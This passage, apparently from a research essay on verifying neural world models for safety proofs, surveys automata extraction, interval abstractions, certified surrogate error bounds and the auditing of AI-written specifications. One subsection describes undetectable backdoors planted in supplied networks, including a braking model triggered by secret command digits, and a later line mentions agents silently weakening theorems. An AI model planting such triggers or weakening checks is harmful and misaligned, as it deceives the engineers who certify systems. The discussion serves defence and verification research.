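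Some methods build automata directly from recorded sequences. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) does this for language-model agents, using only positive examples, and applies the automata to predict failures and stop runs early. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) handles numeric inputs instead of symbols from a short list, which would be necessary for a network that reads the car's speed. Recorded sequences alone can't show what a network does on sequences that weren't recorded.

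### A street map learned from taxi routes

Automata can also serve as a standard for testing a network. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route gives the start, the destination and a list of directions, such as "north, north-west, east". The true world model is an automaton based on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

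The usual test is whether the network's most likely next move is legal, but a program can do well on this test without tracking the state of the game. In one example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A program that always gives every column the same probability uses no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full. Telling two positions apart may require looking many moves ahead.

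Vafa and his co-authors therefore compare longer continuations:

- *Compression* tests two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. The same continuations are legal after both, so the score is the share of cases in which the network makes no false distinction between them.
- *Distinction* tests routes that lead to different situations. Recall is the share of the true differences in legal continuations that the network reproduces. Precision is the share of the network's own distinctions that are true.

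They also tested detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal turns, chosen at random. The table compares three kinds of training data. "Varied shortest routes" are shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths. The last four columns give the share of complete routes that stayed legal when 0%, 1%, 10% or 75% of turns were replaced.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | 0% | 1% | 10% | 75% |
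|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | Nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Varied shortest routes | Nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time, but detours on 1% of turns made almost a third of its routes invalid. A network trained on random walks did much better, probably because random walks include many situations that an efficient driver never gets into. A model of a car trained only on recordings of competent driving may have the same problem.

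Vafa and colleagues then reconstructed the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network. The map contained impossible streets, such as one labelled north-west that ran east. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, and the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's model of Manhattan was incoherent.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute this conclusion after examining the same network's activations. They found a representation of nearly every intersection. Given an intersection and a legal move, they could predict the next intersection from the activations 89% of the time. In their view, the network represents the map well but sometimes loses track of the current position. The representations of thousands of intersections overlap, so when the signal for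 the current position weakens, the network may output a turn that is legal only at another intersection. Artificially strengthening that signal removed much of the probability of illegal turns.

This looks like a better explanation of the errors, but it doesn't make verifying the network through its map any safer. The network still made an illegal move on 8.5% of long trips, and a verifier that analysed only the extracted map would miss all of these moves. A proof would also have to cover how the network keeps track of its position, which is where it fails.

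Changes in training may reduce such errors. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a transformer so that its next internal state can be predicted from its current one and the next symbol. They prove that with perfect training, each internal state would contain everything about the past needed to predict the future, as a state in an automaton does. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that, on the taxi data, training a network to predict several turns at once improved compression but slightly reduced the precision of its distinctions. An additional training term largely avoided this reduction.

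### Finite models that cover the whole network

A finite model can cover everything a network does if a verifier bounds the network's output over whole regions instead of following samples. Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, do this for dynamics models that consist of a network plus random noise with a known distribution:

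1. Divide the states into cells.
2. For each cell and action, use linear bounds to enclose the network's predictions for all states in the cell.
3. From this range and the noise, calculate the smallest and largest probability of moving to each other cell.
4. Find the strategy that is most likely to meet the specification if the worst probabilities within these ranges apply at every step.
5. Split the cells that contribute most to the uncertainty, and repeat.

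Step 3 produces an *interval Markov decision process*, a finite model that gives a range for each transition probability. Adams and colleagues state that the network model's true probability of meeting the specification lies between the bounds computed from the finite model.

Suppose the car's specification forbids speeds above 21 m/s. For all states in one cell, the network predicts a next speed between 20.53 and 20.62 m/s, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s. If the noise is normally distributed, the probability of exceeding 21 m/s in one step is between about 0.01 and 0.03. If the car stays in this cell unless it breaks the limit, the probability that it breaks the limit within ten steps is between about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰). A proof has to use the higher figure. Splitting the cell would narrow the range of predictions and bring the two figures closer together.

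These figures apply to the network with its assumed noise, so the team still has to add the network's error. If each prediction can be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the range becomes 20.43 to 20.72 m/s. This error is half a per cent of the predicted speed, but it more than doubles the risk that the proof must allow for. The largest probability per step rises to about 0.08, and the worst case over ten steps rises to 57%.

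As with grids of test points, the main limit is how quickly the number of cells grows with the number of variables. With 20 intervals per variable, a grid has 400 cells for two variables, 3.2 million for five and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for the 12 variables of a 3D quadcopter. The verifier may also need a range for every pair of cells, or about 10¹³ ranges per action for five variables.

Splitting cells only where necessary helps a great deal. The table gives the sizes and approximate computing times for the three systems that Adams and his co-authors tested.

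| System | State variables | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 2 | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| Car overtaking an obstacle | 3 | 10,000 | 36 minutes |
| Five-dimensional system | 5 | 15,000 | 2 hours |

For the car, a uniform grid as fine as the smallest cells would have had about five times as many cells. The last test had five variables, but three of them covered ranges only a fifth as wide as those of the other two, which made it easier. Even so, its networks had five layers of 100 neurons, so the method can handle fairly large networks when there are few state variables.

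Other teams skip the network and estimate the ranges from observations of the real system. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) gives this kind of guarantee and states an upper limit on the probability that the data were misleading. Nazeri and Soudjani (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, break the finite model into smaller factors. This used up to 23 times less memory than an earlier method and raised the guaranteed probability of success by up to 25 percentage points. Their largest system had four dimensions. Like guarantees from conformal prediction, these hold only under the conditions in which the team collected its data.

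### Abstractions with a measured average error

A network can also learn how to divide up the states. In work published in 2022 and 2023, Florent Delgrange, Ann Nowé and Guillermo Pérez trained an encoder to sort states into a finite number of classes, along with a model of the transitions between classes and a simplified copy of the controller. A *model checker*, a verifier for finite models, can then analyse the result. The classes can follow the system's behaviour instead of a grid, so a system with many variables does not necessarily need an enormous number of classes.

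Guarantees from an extracted model depend on how far its learned transition probabilities are from the real ones. In a simplified calculation, if the two differ by at most 0.001 on average per step, the differences add up to at most 0.04 over the 40 steps of a stop. So if the model checker finds a 1% probability of failure, the true probability is at most 5%.

The average error covers only the states the controller visits. A model that is completely wrong on ice and perfect everywhere else has an average error of 0.001 if one step in a thousand happens on ice. If a new controller drives on ice ten times as often, the average rises to 0.01, and the same calculation allows a failure probability of up to 41%.

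Delgrange (2026) acknowledges this weakness in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*. Current estimates of the error are conservative and often assume that the data distribution is fixed or that the data cover all states. His example is a warehouse robot that learns to deliver packages along a main corridor and then discovers a shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has rarely been there and has never met the forklifts that use it.

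Delgrange proposes models that update their error estimates as data arrive, so that the verifier can mark the shortcut as uncertified. In unfamiliar surroundings, a language model would write a new world model as a program that a model checker can analyze, and revise it whenever the checker finds a problem. The proposal is a research agenda without experiments, and Delgrange expects difficulties with inconsistent programs and slow verification. Observations would still be needed to discover that a program has left out the forklifts, because the model checker only tests the program against the specification.

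### Formulas and programs

*Symbolic regression* searches for a short formula that reproduces given inputs and outputs. SINDy considers only weighted sums of listed terms, while more general programs can freely combine operations such as division and square roots. In 2022, Pablo Lemos and his co-authors applied such a program to a network trained on 30 years of data on the motion of the Sun, planets and large moons. The program's formula for the force was Newton's law of gravitation.

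The network trained on simulated orbits, by contrast, had produced forces that followed no sensible law. The main difference is probably that Lemos and his co-authors built their network to obey Newton's second and third laws and to treat all places and directions alike. Training therefore had to find only the bodies' masses and the force between each pair, and the formula search then had to fit one force instead of the motion of the whole solar system.

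A formula extracted this way still needs an error bound. Newton's law doesn't account for a slow turn of Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century, which Einstein's theory explains. A search that favors short formulas can easily miss such a small effect. For planets, however, researchers can check the formula against centuries of observations without using the network.

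Researchers can sometimes extract a complete program from a network that performs a discrete calculation. For example, a recurrent network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit only has to remember whether to carry a 1. If its internal states form two tight clusters, an extraction algorithm can label them 0 and 1 and write a table with eight rows, one for each combination of the carry and the two digits. A search can then turn the table into formulas. The output digit, for instance, is the remainder after dividing the sum of the carry and the two digits by 2.

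Eric Michaud and co-authors, including Tegmark, automated this process in 2024. Their method produced correct programs for 32 of 62 small algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, then a leading language model, solved 30 of the tasks but failed on 13 that the extraction method solved. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones. The method is useful for safety because a verifier can check the finished program directly against the specification, and the team can then run the program instead of the network.

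It is much less clear how to extract a finite-state or symbolic model from a large network, or from one that models continuous quantities. Beckmann and his co-authors recovered most of the map from the taxi network, which has 1.5 billion parameters, but did not recover a program that reproduces the network's behaviour. A braking model has no natural clusters to label, because speed and grip vary continuously.

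## Fast surrogate models with proven error bounds

A team that extracts a formula from a network still has to show that the formula is accurate. Showing accuracy is much easier when engineers already know the governing equation and only lack the time to solve it. They can substitute each approximate answer into the equation and calculate how much the two sides differ. This check works however the answer was produced, so they can use a neural network that nobody understands.

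For the car, the equation might describe how heat spreads through a brake disc. Overheated brakes slow a car less, so a proof that the car stops in time may need an upper bound on the disc's temperature. If a detailed solution takes minutes for each combination of speed, load and air temperature, engineers will want a faster surrogate.

### Bounding the error from the residual

A computer usually divides the disc into small pieces, which turns the equation into a large system of linear equations, *Au* = *f*. Here *u* lists the unknown temperatures, *f* describes the heat supplied, and the matrix *A* describes how the pieces exchange heat. Suppose a surrogate proposes the answer *w*. We can then bound its error without knowing *u*:

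1. Calculate the *residual* *r* = *f* − *Aw*, the amount by which *w* fails to satisfy the equation. (In a grey-box model, the residual is a difference from an observation, but here nobody has observed anything.)
2. Since *f* = *Au*, the residual equals *A*(*u* − *w*), which is *A* times the unknown error.
3. Find a number *α*, the *stability constant*, such that multiplying any vector by *A* makes it at least *α* times as long.
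4. The residual is then at least *α* times as long as the error, so the error is at most the length of the residual divided by *α*.

For example, take the equations 2*u*₁ = 2 and 5*u*₂ = 5, and suppose the surrogate's answer is (0.9, 1.02). The residual is (2 − 1.8, 5 − 5.1) = (0.2, −0.1), with length 0.224. Multiplying by *A* makes every vector at least twice as long, so the error is at most 0.112. The exact solution is (1, 1), so the true error is 0.102.

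This bound is at most 2.5 times the true error. Multiplying by *A* makes a vector at most five times as long, so the residual is at most five times the error, and dividing by 2 gives the factor of 2.5.

The residual alone is a poor measure of the error. If the first equation were 0.002*u*₁ = 0.002, a residual of 0.2 would mean that *u*₁ is wrong by 100. Overestimating *α* is also dangerous. Using 4 instead of 2 in the example would give a "bound" of 0.056, about half the true error.

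### The reduced basis method

Engineers often have to solve the same equation for many different inputs. Rozza, Huynh and Patera (2008), in *Reduced basis approximation and a posteriori error estimation*, give the example of a crack in an aircraft engine or a concrete support, where somebody on site needs to know quickly what load the part can still bear. The solutions for different inputs usually resemble each other, so a weighted sum of a few stored solutions can approximate a new one. The *reduced basis method* uses this as follows:

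1. Solve the full model for one input and store the solution.
2. Approximate the solutions for many other inputs by weighted sums of the stored ones. Finding the weights means solving a small system with one unknown per stored solution.
3. Calculate the error bound for each of these inputs.
4. Solve the full model where the bound is largest, store that solution too, and repeat until the bound is small enough for every input tried.

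Suppose the second equation in the example becomes *μu*₂ = 5, where *μ* ranges from 2.5 to 5. The solution for *μ* = 5 is (1, 1). If the method stores only this solution, it approximates every other one by *c* × (1, 1), choosing *c* so that the two parts of the residual add up to zero. For *μ* = 4, *c* is 7/6, the error bound is 0.24 and the true error is 0.19. The bound is largest, 0.79, at *μ* = 2.5, so the method solves the full system there and stores the solution, (1, 2). Every other solution is a weighted sum of (1, 1) and (1, 2), so the method doesn't need to store any more.

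The bound also protects the user when the search misses an important input. The approximation for that input may be poor, but its error bound will be large, so the user will know not to rely on it.

A fast answer requires a lower bound on *α* that can be computed quickly for each new input. For many equations, one can compute *α* for a single reference input and scale it down. If no coefficient falls below 80% of its reference value, *α* can't fall below 80% of its reference value either. In the example, moving from *μ* = 5 to *μ* = 4 gives a lower bound of 1.6, although *α* is still 2, and the error bound rises from 0.24 to 0.29. *Certified Reduced Basis Method for Affinely Parametric Isogeometric Analysis NURBS Approximation* (2017) instead uses the successive constraint method, which draws on information from neighbouring inputs.

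For some problems even that may take too much computation. *A Hierarchical A-Posteriori Error Estimator for the Reduced Basis Method* (2018) therefore estimates the error from the difference between a coarse and a finer approximation. The estimate is a valid bound only if the finer approximation is closer to the solution by a known factor, which must be justified.

Reduced models can save a lot of computing time. *A new certified hierarchical and adaptive RB-ML-ROM surrogate model for parametrized PDEs* (Haasdonk, Kleikamp and colleagues, 2022) simulates the heating of a building, with 28 adjustable inputs describing its walls, doors and heaters. The full model had 321,206 unknowns at each of 1,000 time steps and took 216 seconds per solution on average. The reduced model took 4.9 seconds.

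### Where the method struggles

Moving fronts are difficult because a weighted sum can't shift a stored solution to a new position. Suppose hot water flows into a cold pipe, with 100 °C behind the front and 20 °C ahead of it. If the stored solutions have the front at 1 m and at 2 m, an equal mixture has 60 °C water in between instead of a front at 1.5 m. Placing the front to within a centimetre would take dozens of stored solutions for every metre of pipe. The error bound remains valid, but the method loses much of its speed with that many stored solutions.

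Close to a resonance, a small force has a large effect on a vibrating system, so *α* is close to zero and the error bound becomes very large. Rozza and colleagues say that this often limits the range of inputs the method can handle.

For a nonlinear equation, the second step of the derivation fails because the residual is no longer a fixed matrix times the error. A bound then requires a limit on the nonlinear part, and that limit may hold only near the exact solution. *Accurate and efficient evaluation of the a posteriori error estimator* (2012) notes that in some nonlinear problems no bound is possible until the approximation is very accurate. In 2008, Rozza and colleagues described rigorous bounds for the equations of fluid flow as complicated and limited to very few inputs.

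### Using a network only when its bound is small enough

Haasdonk and colleagues added a neural network to make the building simulation faster still. A network that predicted the room temperature directly would give them nothing to put back into the heat equation. Their network instead predicts the weights of the stored solutions, which describe the temperature throughout the building, so the usual bound applies. For each new input, the program does the following:

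1. The network predicts the weights, and the program calculates the error bound.
2. If the bound is within the chosen tolerance, the program returns this answer.
3. If not, it solves the reduced model and checks that bound. It also keeps the result for training the network.
4. If the second bound is too large as well, it solves the full model and adds the solution to the stored ones.

They ran this program on 10,000 random inputs. It needed the full model for the first 12 and trained the network three times. The network's answers passed the check for 36% of inputs after the first training, 59% after the second and 98% after the third.

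At the average times reported, 10,000 full solutions would have taken 25 days. The reduced model alone would have taken about 14 hours, and adding the network cuts this to about nine hours, including its training. Most of the saving therefore came from the reduced basis, and the network, at 2.1 seconds per answer, helped mainly because there were so many inputs. In another test, which used a different kind of learned model and needed only 157 evaluations, Haasdonk and colleagues concluded that they could have done without it.

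A badly trained network makes this program slower but no less accurate, because the program rejects the network's bad answers. This is very useful for simulations that engineers run in advance. During an emergency stop, however, a car can't wait 216 seconds for the full model. It would need a backup action that is safe even without an answer from the program, such as assuming that the brakes are overheated and keeping to a lower speed from the start.

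### Physics-informed networks

A *physics-informed neural network* approximates the solution of an equation. Its inputs are typically time and position, and training reduces the equation's residual at sampled points, so it needs few or no recorded solutions. *Certified machine learning* (Hillebrecht and Unger, 2022) derives an error bound for such networks when the equation describes how a state changes over time. Let *L* be the Lipschitz constant of the equation's right-hand side. If the network starts from the correct state and its residual never exceeds *δ*, its error after *t* seconds is at most *δ*(e^(*Lt*) − 1)/*L*. This is the continuous-time counterpart of the earlier bound on step-by-step predictions.

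Suppose the car slows at 5 + 0.001*v*² m/s², where the second term is air resistance, and a network predicts its speed during a stop from 20 m/s. *L* is then 0.04 per second. If the residual never exceeds 0.05 m/s², the predicted speed is wrong by at most 0.22 m/s after four seconds, and the distance calculated from it is wrong by at most 0.42 m, which is well within the car's 20 m margin.

Over longer times the bound can become useless. One of Hillebrecht and Unger's tests used a quantity *x* that decays at the rate 2*x*, so *L* is 2. With a residual of at most 0.01, the general bound is 0.27 after two seconds and 2.4 million after ten. The true error never exceeds 0.005, because errors in this system decay just as *x* does. For linear equations, Hillebrecht and Unger prove a second bound that accounts for this decay and gives 0.005 here. For nonlinear equations, they suggest remeasuring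 the state from time to time and restarting the bound.

Their other test covered four seconds of a pendulum on a moving cart. The bound held throughout, but they had split this time into 50 short intervals and started each from a state calculated by a conventional method. The test therefore doesn't show that the bound would be useful over four seconds without restarts. They also estimated *L* from sampled points, and warn that this can invalidate the bound.

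*Residual-Based Error Bound for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Liu, Huang and Protopapas, 2023) gives error bounds for most linear ordinary differential equations, some nonlinear ones, and first-order linear partial differential equations. *Prediction error certification for PINNs* (2025) applies error certification to Stokes flow, the slow movement of a viscous fluid.

### Bounding the residual between the sample points

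The calculation for the car assumed that the residual stays below 0.05 m/s² at every moment, but training checks it only at sampled points. *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) extends the verifier CROWN to bound the residual over a whole region. The residual contains rates of change of the network's output. These are also functions of the weights, so a program can enclose them between linear bounds in much the same way as the output. The program then repeatedly splits the region where the bound is furthest from the largest sampled value.

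They tested the method on four networks, most of them from earlier research. The table gives the largest squared residual found by sampling, the proven bound, and the time the proof took on a laptop. The numbers for different equations aren't comparable.

| Equation | 10,000 samples | 1 million samples | Proven bound | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers (a simplified model of fluid flow) | 0.0012 | 0.018 | 0.103 | 3 days |
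| Schrödinger (quantum mechanics) | 0.0007 | 0.0008 | 0.0056 | 14 days |
| Allen–Cahn (separation of alloys) | 10.74 | 10.76 | 10.84 | 8 days |
| Diffusion–sorption (pollutants in groundwater) | 0.0011 | 21.09 | 21.34 | 28 days |

The last row shows the risk of relying on samples. The network looked accurate with 10,000 samples, but a million revealed a squared residual about 19,000 times as large. The proven bound of 21.34 shows that the residual is hardly any larger elsewhere.

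None of these figures bounds the solution's error, because that would also require a stability constant or something similar. For Burgers' equation, Eiras and colleagues found that networks with smaller residuals tended to have smaller errors, but this correlation doesn't prove an error bound.

The computing times are a serious drawback. Each of these networks covers a single case, with time and position as its only inputs, and a conventional solver needs only about a minute for the diffusion–sorption equation. The reduced basis method seems much more practical for linear problems with many cases, since it computes each answer and its bound in seconds.

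### Networks that supply candidates for computer-assisted proofs

When mathematicians need only one solution, they can use a *computer-assisted proof*, which is slow but rigorous. It starts from an approximate solution and bounds everything the computation neglected. According to *Extreme flows* (2026), such a proof bounds both the error from discretising the equation and the rounding errors, typically using *interval arithmetic*, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it.

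In *Rigorously Certified Neural-Network Computation of Nonlinear Water Waves at Near-Machine Precision*, Shavit, Wang and Buckmaster (2026) used physics-informed networks to look for steep water waves that travel without changing shape. They chose one candidate, refined it with further networks and a conventional method, and wrote it as a sum of 150 cosine terms and a constant. They then used interval arithmetic to prove that the sum's residual is at most 1.78 × 10⁻¹³ everywhere. The theorem is about this sum, so its proof does not depend on the networks used to find it.

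They also used the proof language Lean to check the reasoning from the numerical bounds to the theorem. As far as they know, nobody had previously completed this whole chain for a solution discovered by a neural network. But Lean doesn't repeat the interval calculation, so a mistake in its hundreds of lines of code, written with substantial help from a language model, could still make the bound wrong.

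The proof of the residual bound is complete in this sense, but Shavit and colleagues stress that they haven't proved an exact wave exists near their candidate. A tiny residual doesn't guarantee that an exact solution exists. For example, *x* = 0 satisfies *x*² + 0.0001 = 0 to within 0.0001, yet no real number satisfies it exactly.

An existence proof also needs a stability bound near the candidate and a limit on the nonlinear part. For *x*² = 2, the candidate 1.5 has a residual of 0.25. Between 1.4 and 1.6, *x*² changes by at least 2.8 per unit of *x*. Lowering *x* by 0.25/2.8, or about 0.09, is therefore enough to bring *x*² down to 2, so an exact solution lies within 0.09 of the candidate. The water wave still lacks a stability bound and a limit on the nonlinear part.

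### Errors in the equation itself

A residual bound is an upper limit on the distance between the surrogate's output and the solution of the equation used to compute the residual. For the reduced basis method, that equation is normally the discretised system, so Rozza and colleagues measure accuracy relative to a finite element model, which divides an object into small pieces. The bounds in *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) are also relative to a discretised system.

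Discretisation can change how a system behaves. Suppose a quantity decays at ten times its value per second, and a program calculates it in steps of 0.3 seconds. Each step multiplies the value by 1 − 10 × 0.3 = −2, so the computed values grow in magnitude while the true ones shrink. *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof in Analysis* (Rychlik, 2026) proves that a standard method can make a two-variable system settle into a cycle of four states that doesn't exist in the original equation. A surrogate could reproduce this false cycle and still have a tiny error bound relative to the discretised system.

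Even an exact solution of the original equation can be wrong about the world. The network that predicts the car's speed has the same residual of 0.05 m/s² on dry asphalt and on ice, because the residual measures only how closely the network satisfies the equation.

A safety proof has to add these errors together. Suppose the brakes work properly below 420 °C, and the surrogate predicts that the disc will reach 380 °C. If the surrogate is within 5 °C of the discretised system, which is within 10 °C of the heat equation, which is within 20 °C of the real disc, the disc stays below 415 °C. If wear makes the equation wrong by up to 40 °C instead, the disc could reach 435 °C and the proof fails. A better surrogate can lower that bound by at most 5 °C, so the team would have to measure worn discs or improve the equation.

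## Whether people must be able to read the model

A worn brake disc is thinner than a new one, so the same stop makes it hotter. An engineer reading the heat equation can find the disc's thickness in it and notice that the value is for a new disc. A network that predicts the temperature directly from speed and load has no parameter for thickness, though its users can still discover the problem if they think to measure worn discs.

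Advocates of readable models generalise from cases like this:

1. Some errors in a model show up in no data that anyone has.
2. Only someone who understands the model's assumptions can notice such errors.
3. A black-box model has no assumptions to inspect.
4. So a proof that relies on a black-box model can't justify high confidence.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* states that the model should "ideally" be interpretable but does not require it. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, concludes that a world model must be symbolic or conventional software, not a neural network.

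### Errors that no data reveal

Such errors almost certainly exist, since ten thousand stops on ice-free roads can't show how a car brakes on ice. They do no harm if the system never leaves the conditions in the data, but designers can ensure this only for conditions that the model's inputs describe. A car that keeps to recorded speeds and following distances can still drive onto a wet road if nobody recorded wetness, and knowing to include wetness takes some knowledge of tyres.

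It is less clear that only someone who understands the assumptions can notice these errors. A program can compare two models' predictions without any understanding of either model. If a network trained in summer predicts a stop within 40 m at every temperature, and a friction formula predicts 200 m below freezing, the team can see from the disagreement where to measure. But one of the models has to account for ice, and it probably does because somebody knew about ice. People who understand a model can also miss its errors. Moisseiff knew the equations for suspension bridges as well as anyone, and he still missed the effect that destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

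### Whether a black box has assumptions

Worden imagines a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin. If it passes 120 tests, we know only that 120 entries are right. We trust an ordinary calculator because a short theory of how it works lets us prove that it is right for every pair of numbers. He argues that the only theory of a large neural network is a list of billions of weights, and that the only way to use that list is to run the network, so nobody could prove anything general about it.

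This claim is too strong, because verifiers do prove general properties of networks with thousands of weights that nobody understands. Even the table can be checked for factors up to 1,000, since a program that multiplies in the usual way can go through all million entries within seconds. The check needs a reliable standard of comparison, such as the known equation that a surrogate approximates. A model of tyres on real roads has no such standard, so Worden's worry about extrapolating from tests still applies.

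A black-box model also depends on assumptions that aren't written in its weights, such as that the data cover the operating conditions or that future runs will resemble the calibration runs. People can dispute these assumptions, but they are so broad that an expert has little specific to check. The assumption that new roads resemble the old ones could fail in many ways, whereas a tyre engineer can measure whether the coefficient of friction is at least 0.34. A proof with a black-box model can still justify high confidence if someone can establish the broad assumptions independently, which is much easier for a drone in a closed hall than for a car on public roads.

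### Giving "collision" a meaning in the model

A better argument for readability is that the specification *d* > 0 has no meaning in a model without a variable for the gap. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires the model to describe the world in enough detail to express the specification. It also notes that a more abstract state can make specifications easier to write and proofs easier to find, but may make predictions less accurate.

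If the state is a list of unnamed numbers, a team can train a classifier to recognise collisions from those numbers and use its output in the specification. The paper allows such learned definitions inside an otherwise readable formula. But the classifier can be wrong too. If every collision in its training data was head-on, it may miss a car that scrapes along the side of the obstacle. A verifier could then prove that the car never collides on a route where it does.

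"Harm" is harder to specify because people disagree about borderline cases. A readable specification shows what its writers decided, though it can't settle these disagreements. If the writers count only impacts above 10 km/h as harm, a cyclist can see this and object.

This argument requires only readable variables. The function that computes their next values can be a black box.

### Faults planted in a supplied network

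A team may buy its model from a supplier it doesn't fully trust. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and her co-authors showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest supplier can plant a fault in a classifier that no practical amount of testing will find. The classifier behaves normally unless an input carries a secret signal, which the supplier can add by changing the input slightly. For some types of model, even examining the weights doesn't reveal the fault.

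A braking model could have a similar fault. It might correctly predict weak braking on ice, but predict a deceleration of 9 m/s² when the last decimal places of the brake command form a secret code. If the same supplier provides a controller that always uses such commands, a verifier will certify the car, and the car will crash on ice.

Besides reading the model, there are two other defences against a fault of this kind. The fault makes the output jump, so a small proven Lipschitz constant, together with closely spaced test points, rules it out. The buyer can also train a new network on its own data. Both alternatives are feasible for a braking model with three inputs, but much harder for a simulator with billions of weights.

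### How well people notice mistakes

Readable models and specifications are often wrong. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and his co-authors examined three formally verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers, and found 16 bugs. They found none in the verified protocols, so the proofs had worked. Most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the unverified code around the verified parts, and some were in the specifications, so the mistakes were mainly in things that people could have read.

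In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors tested whether clear models help people notice errors. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Some could see its formula, and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw a short formula were better at working out what the model would predict. But seeing the formula did not help people notice the model's large mistakes about unusual apartments, and sometimes made them worse at it, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

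*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can understand formal specifications. Its 62 participants read rules for robots playing capture the flag and judged whether the rules were valid, meaning that every plan that followed them would win. The rules were in signal temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen and when. On average, participants answered 45% of the questions correctly. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

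Most participants had little experience with formal methods. Those with more did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People were especially bad at spotting rules that allowed the robots to lose, the mistake that matters most for safety. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed such specifications were interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on people.

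These results are discouraging, but the task was to work out everything that a set of rules allows, which a verifier can do. People are still needed to judge whether the rules and assumptions match the world and what they want. For example, a tyre engineer can tell that a friction coefficient of 0.51 is too high for a wet road without deriving a stopping distance.

### Auditing what machines write

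AI systems can write formal models far faster than people can read them. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 5,000 hours, or about two and a half working years, to read a million lines once, and would still miss some errors.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AuXSpec*, measured this for programming problems. Language models wrote each specification in two versions, one that states what a correct answer is and one that a computer can run to check answers. One of the researchers, experienced with Lean, compared 300 problems with their original descriptions without help from any model and found errors in 21. Some of the errors were in the programs rather than the specifications. Separately, the team tried to prove that the two versions of each specification agree.

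Together, the reading and the proofs revealed 14 errors in the specifications. Nine were found only by reading, because both versions contained the same misunderstanding and the proof had therefore succeeded. The reader missed two others, which were found only in the proof attempts. One of these two came from missing brackets. The text seemed to mean "for every *i* below *n*, A holds exactly when B does", but Lean grouped it differently, and the resulting specification rejected every answer.

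Two reviewers also checked 100 specifications that had already passed automatic tests and review by AI judges. They confirmed 90, and they agreed on all 20 that both examined. All ten errors were missing conditions on the input, such as a range of permitted values. A similar omission could be dangerous in a world model. A braking formula without the condition "below 25 m/s" would still predict normal braking after the tyres had lost contact with a wet road.

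Some evidence suggests that language models write poor specifications when their source material is wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave three models incorrect programs. Only about a third to a half of the syntactically correct specifications they wrote were right. GPT-5.5 produced more syntactically correct specifications than the other two models, but its overall success rate was only slightly higher.

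AI agents can also help read formal specifications. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran agents on CLEVER, a set of 161 programming problems with human-written Lean specifications. The agents found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of the problems, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. Earlier automatic testing had flagged only 18. In 13 further problems, the English description had more than one reasonable interpretation.

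The CLEVER result is evidence against trusting a specification just because people wrote it, but it also gives a new reason to want a readable model. Each mistake was a mismatch between a formal text and an English description, and the agents could find it by comparing what the two meant. They could not have compared a list of weights with the description in this way.

People still seem to be necessary for the final judgement. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) found language models useful for flagging suspicious specifications but unreliable as final judges. In the case studies in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026), which is closer to world modelling, the largest improvement came from experts who fixed the intended representations and assumptions in advance. This kept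 the agents from silently changing what the numbers meant or weakening the theorem.

Nobody will check all of a million-line model, but an expert can look up one part of it, such as how it treats tyre friction, and dispute it.

### Reading only the assumptions

In the 2026 version of ARIA's thesis, Ammann proposes a similar division of work. She argues that as proofs grow, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people should audit those carefully. ARIA wants tools that show the reader edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that a small team can audit the work of a much larger group of AI agents.

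Software already does part of this. Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on, and Wang and colleagues confirmed that their 3,037 proofs that the two versions agree used only three standard axioms. But an assumption about the world, such as "the deceleration is 5 m/s²", can also be written as a definition, and then no list of axioms will include it. A world model consists largely of such definitions, so reading only the assumptions could mean reading most of the model.

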